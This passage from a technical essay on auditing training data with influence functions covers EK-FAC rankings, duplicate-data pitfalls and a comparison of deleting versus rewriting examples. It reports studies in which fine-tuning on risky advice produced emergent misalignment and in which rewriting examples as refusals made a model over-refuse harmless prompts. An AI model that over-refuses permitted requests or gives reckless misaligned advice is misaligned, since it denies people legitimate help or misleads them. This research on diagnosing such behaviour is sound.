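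An auditor who relied on the filters would have missed most of the data that mattered, though a person reading the sentences might not have. The filter for a pattern involving "themselves" rejected one influential sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", because its subject contained no relative clause, but a linguist would see the connection at once. Across the 11 patterns where a comparison was possible, influential sentences met the filter's structural conditions a median of 4.7 times as often as random ones. Patterns that linguists classify together also shared more influential sentences, with an average overlap of 11.7%, compared with 5.8% for unrelated patterns.

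EK-FAC scores therefore identified data that had a causal role and still had human-readable structure, although the categories written beforehand were too narrow. The experiment had no raw-gradient version, so we can't tell whether the curvature correction helped. Dai and colleagues also didn't check by hand how many direct examples slipped past the filters, and the largest drops tended to occur for patterns that the models had barely learned. On one type of question, the full models chose the right sentence only 31% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

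### Why a person has to understand the list

Removing 100 flagged examples may fix a model, but the fix covers only that dataset. The developer's next dataset will contain different examples, and a list of document numbers doesn't show which of them to leave out. The developer can turn a description such as "investment advice that never mentions losses" into a filtering rule. The description also helps the auditor explain a decision to the developer or a regulator, who may reasonably not accept a score alone as grounds for deleting data.

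A reader can also catch wrong attributions, which Sindlinger and colleagues warn could lead to unfair compensation, unwarranted blame or the removal of harmless data. For instance, an auditor who saw that half of a list consisted of short fragments would know that normalisation had distorted the ranking.

Reading examples in groups also helps with a weakness of scoring them one at a time. Patel, Karimireddy and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* that exact scores for single examples can fail badly when a dataset contains duplicates. Their proof uses a model that copies the label of the nearest training example. Suppose the test cases fall at ten locations of nearly equal importance, and the training data contain ten copies of the right example for each location. Removing any one copy doesn't change the model's predictions, so every leave-one-out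 score is zero.

A Shapley score averages an example's contribution over all the orders in which the data could be added, so it divides a location's value equally among its ten copies. If one location is slightly more important than the others, its ten copies take the top ten places in the ranking, and someone reading only those ten would miss the nine other things the model depends on. Patel and colleagues don't analyse influence functions in this proof, but a ranking by influence could contain the same repetition. They recommend removing duplicates and checking that the data cover the relevant cases before scoring, then choosing a suitable size of unit to score.

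### Deleting examples or rewriting them

A common objection to influence functions is that calling them counterfactual is misleading, because they don't approximate leave-one-out retraining in neural networks. The low correlations that Bae and colleagues found support this. Practitioners can still argue, more modestly, that few other methods connect a large model's behaviour to individual documents, and that the scores can help auditors choose which changes to the data to test. If a model repeats false claims about a region's history, influential documents might show whether the claims came from propaganda in the training data or the model fabricated them because it had too little information. An auditor can then test that explanation by retraining.

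This leaves open which change to test. Luo and colleagues studied this question in September 2026, using a model's tendency to abstain from questions it can't reliably answer. Their query was the average log-probability of 300 suitable abstentions. For each of four models, they ranked the fine-tuning data with EK-FAC and selected the 2.5% of examples at each end of the ranking. In theory, the model should abstain more when the "helpful" examples get more weight and less when the "harmful" ones do. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or replaced the answers while keeping the questions, then retrained from the same base model with the data in a fixed order.

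Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak, unstable effects that were sometimes opposite to those predicted. Replacing the answers worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained when the new answers were abstentions.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
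|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Replacing the answers with ones that attempted the question made the models abstain less. But in OLMo2-7B, rewriting the "harmful" examples also lowered the share of abstentions that were appropriate from 77% to 68%.

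Refusals of harmful requests followed the same pattern in OLMo2-7B. On one set of harmful prompts, the safety score rose from 0.792 to 0.880 when the researchers rewrote the "helpful" examples as refusals, but only to 0.795 when they rewrote random ones. Deleting the "helpful" examples gave the same score as deleting the "harmful" ones, 0.784, although the two should have had opposite effects. The model trained on the rewritten "helpful" examples also refused too much, and its score on harmless prompts that look risky fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

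A weak result from deletion doesn't prove that the examples were a poor choice. Rewriting their answers worked better than rewriting random examples, which shows that the ranking found examples where a new answer has an unusually large effect. But the influence score predicts the effect of the original answers, and this experiment doesn't confirm that prediction. Rewriting could therefore help an auditor repair a model, but it would provide little evidence of what caused the behaviour.

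Luo and colleagues also compared EK-FAC with other ways of choosing examples, including the dot product and cosine of raw gradients. In OLMo2-1B, EK-FAC led to the largest and most lasting changes, and most of the alternatives stayed much closer to random selection when the new answers were abstentions. This is direct evidence for the curvature correction at a billion parameters, though from only one model and one behaviour. Paulo and colleagues had found little difference between EK-FAC and the raw cosine when they deleted bad advice, so how much the correction helps may depend on what the auditor does with the examples.

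### An invented audit

In a hypothetical audit, a developer fine-tunes a model on 10,000 examples, and the model then gives reckless advice in 20% of test conversations. Reviewers have already labelled the training examples they consider harmful. Two methods each flag 100 examples, and the auditor retrains the model without each set in turn.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged examples | 100 | 100 |
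| Flagged examples labelled harmful | 90 | 30 |
| Reckless advice after removal | 12% | 4% |

Method A has three times the precision of method B, and three times the recall because both flagged the same number of examples. It is the better choice for giving a reviewer evidence or finding as many labelled examples as possible. Method B is provisionally the better choice for reducing the behaviour. These results do not show that the 70 other examples method B flagged are harmful, or that the 90 harmful ones method A flagged are unimportant.

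If each rate comes from 500 conversations, the gap of 8 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it probably isn't due to the choice of conversations, but it could still be due to a lucky training run. The auditor should repeat both removals with several seeds and add a control that removes 100 random examples. If random removal also brings the rate down to 12%, method A is no better than picking examples at random. The auditor should also test the model's other abilities, since a model that refuses everything or writes nonsense would also give reckless advice less often.

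The most informative next step is to split method B's set and retrain without each part:

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the 30 labelled examples is enough | Method B found the harmful examples with the most effect | Compare them with the harmful examples that only method A flagged |
| Removing the other 70 is enough | The labels miss an important cause | Have reviewers compare the 70 with random examples, without knowing which are which |
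| Neither removal does much alone | Each part can sustain the behaviour without the other | Look for near-duplicates and remove larger groups |
| Each removal has part of the effect | Both kinds of example contribute | Remove the sets from both methods together |

If reviewers find a pattern in the 70 examples, the developer needs a new label for it. If they can't find one but the effect holds across seeds, removing the examples is still reasonable. The audit report should then say that nobody can explain why the removal works, and that the problem may return with new data. The developer may also want to remove the harmful examples that method A found, because they could cause behaviour that the test conversations don't cover.

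A milder version of this conflict occurred in an experiment by Rosser and Lee. To check their methods, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture produced emergent misalignment. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.72% |
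| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation shifts | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Linear classifier on activations | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

EK-FAC removed 191 more risky examples than the method based on activation shifts, but left the model misaligned about twice as often. The difference could come from which risky examples each method removed, or from chance variation in training, since each method has only one measured misalignment rate. Otherwise, methods that removed more risky examples reduced misalignment more. When a recognisable category of examples causes the behaviour, finding and removing those examples works very well, and the judge found them without gradients.

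### Grouping in one space and scoring in another

An auditor can use one measure of similarity to form readable groups and another to score influence accurately. The auditor could group the examples by raw gradients, text embeddings or source, ask a person to describe each group, and then apply the curvature correction. Because first-order influence scores are additive, the auditor can total them for any grouping, and the correction affects how the groups rank but not which examples they contain. The scores have to be dot products, since cosines don't add up to a predicted effect.

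In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) provide the best evidence that such totals are useful. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets and built 1,700 groups per dataset, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They formed some groups by clustering the inputs and others by clustering raw gradients, so these tests used one space for grouping and another for scoring. Predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predicted sizes were much less accurate and usually too small.

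An auditor can also group training data by the people or rules that produced it. In a language task, Koh and colleagues found no correlation between a crowdworker's influence and the number of examples they contributed. These groups are easy to understand and act on, since a developer can stop using a source.

The underestimation follows from the formula. If the loss is quadratic, removing group $S$ moves the parameters by

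$$\frac1n\,(H-H_S)^{-1}\sum_{z\in S}g_z,$$

where $H_S$ is the part of the curvature that comes from the group itself. The influence estimate uses $H^{-1}$ instead. Along a direction where the group supplies a share $s$ of the curvature, the true shift is $1/(1-s)$ times the estimate. With a share of 1% the error hardly matters, but with a share of 90% the true shift is ten times as large. The groups most at risk are those whose members share a direction that little else in the dataset uses. The correction shrinks their influence because of curvature that would disappear along with the group. Koh and colleagues found that recomputing the curvature after removal gave accurate predictions in most of their tests, but this requires a new inverse for every group. They also constructed cases in which the simple total fails to rank groups well.

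A further error arises because the query loss is not a straight line in the parameters. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct for this by adding a second-order term:

$$\frac1n\,g_q^\top u_S+\frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^\top H_q\,u_S,\qquad u_S=H^{-1}\sum_{z\in S}g_z,$$

where $H_q$ is the Hessian of the query loss. Expanding the last term gives one contribution for every pair of examples in the group. Suppose 20 near-duplicates each have a first-order effect of 0.01 on the query loss, and each pairwise product $u_i^\top H_q u_j/n^2$ is 0.001. The simple total is $20\times0.01=0.2$. The pairs add $\tfrac12\times20^2\times0.001=0.2$, which doubles the estimate. If removing each example instead lowered the loss by 0.01, the pairs would cancel the whole predicted reduction.

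In tests on logistic regressions, small networks and an image classifier, the extra term substantially improved the rank correlation with actual retraining. Heo and colleagues also used it to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, where it beat earlier methods on five of seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest ordinary influence had done worse than choosing at random, probably because the top examples were too similar.

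A better metric can't make up for a grouping that misses the cause. If influential examples are scattered across many topics, as the sentences outside the grammatical filters might be, grouping by topic could give every group a similar total. Strong influences of opposite sign can also cancel within a group. An auditor should report positive and negative influence separately for each group, compare the totals with those of random groups of the same sizes, and read the most influential examples outside the leading groups.

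Kowal and colleagues nearly tested the whole proposal in language models when they removed training examples in groups, one feature at a time, but their comparison varied the query. Scoring the same groups with and without the curvature correction, then retraining, would show whether an auditor can keep the readable groups and still gain accuracy from the correction.
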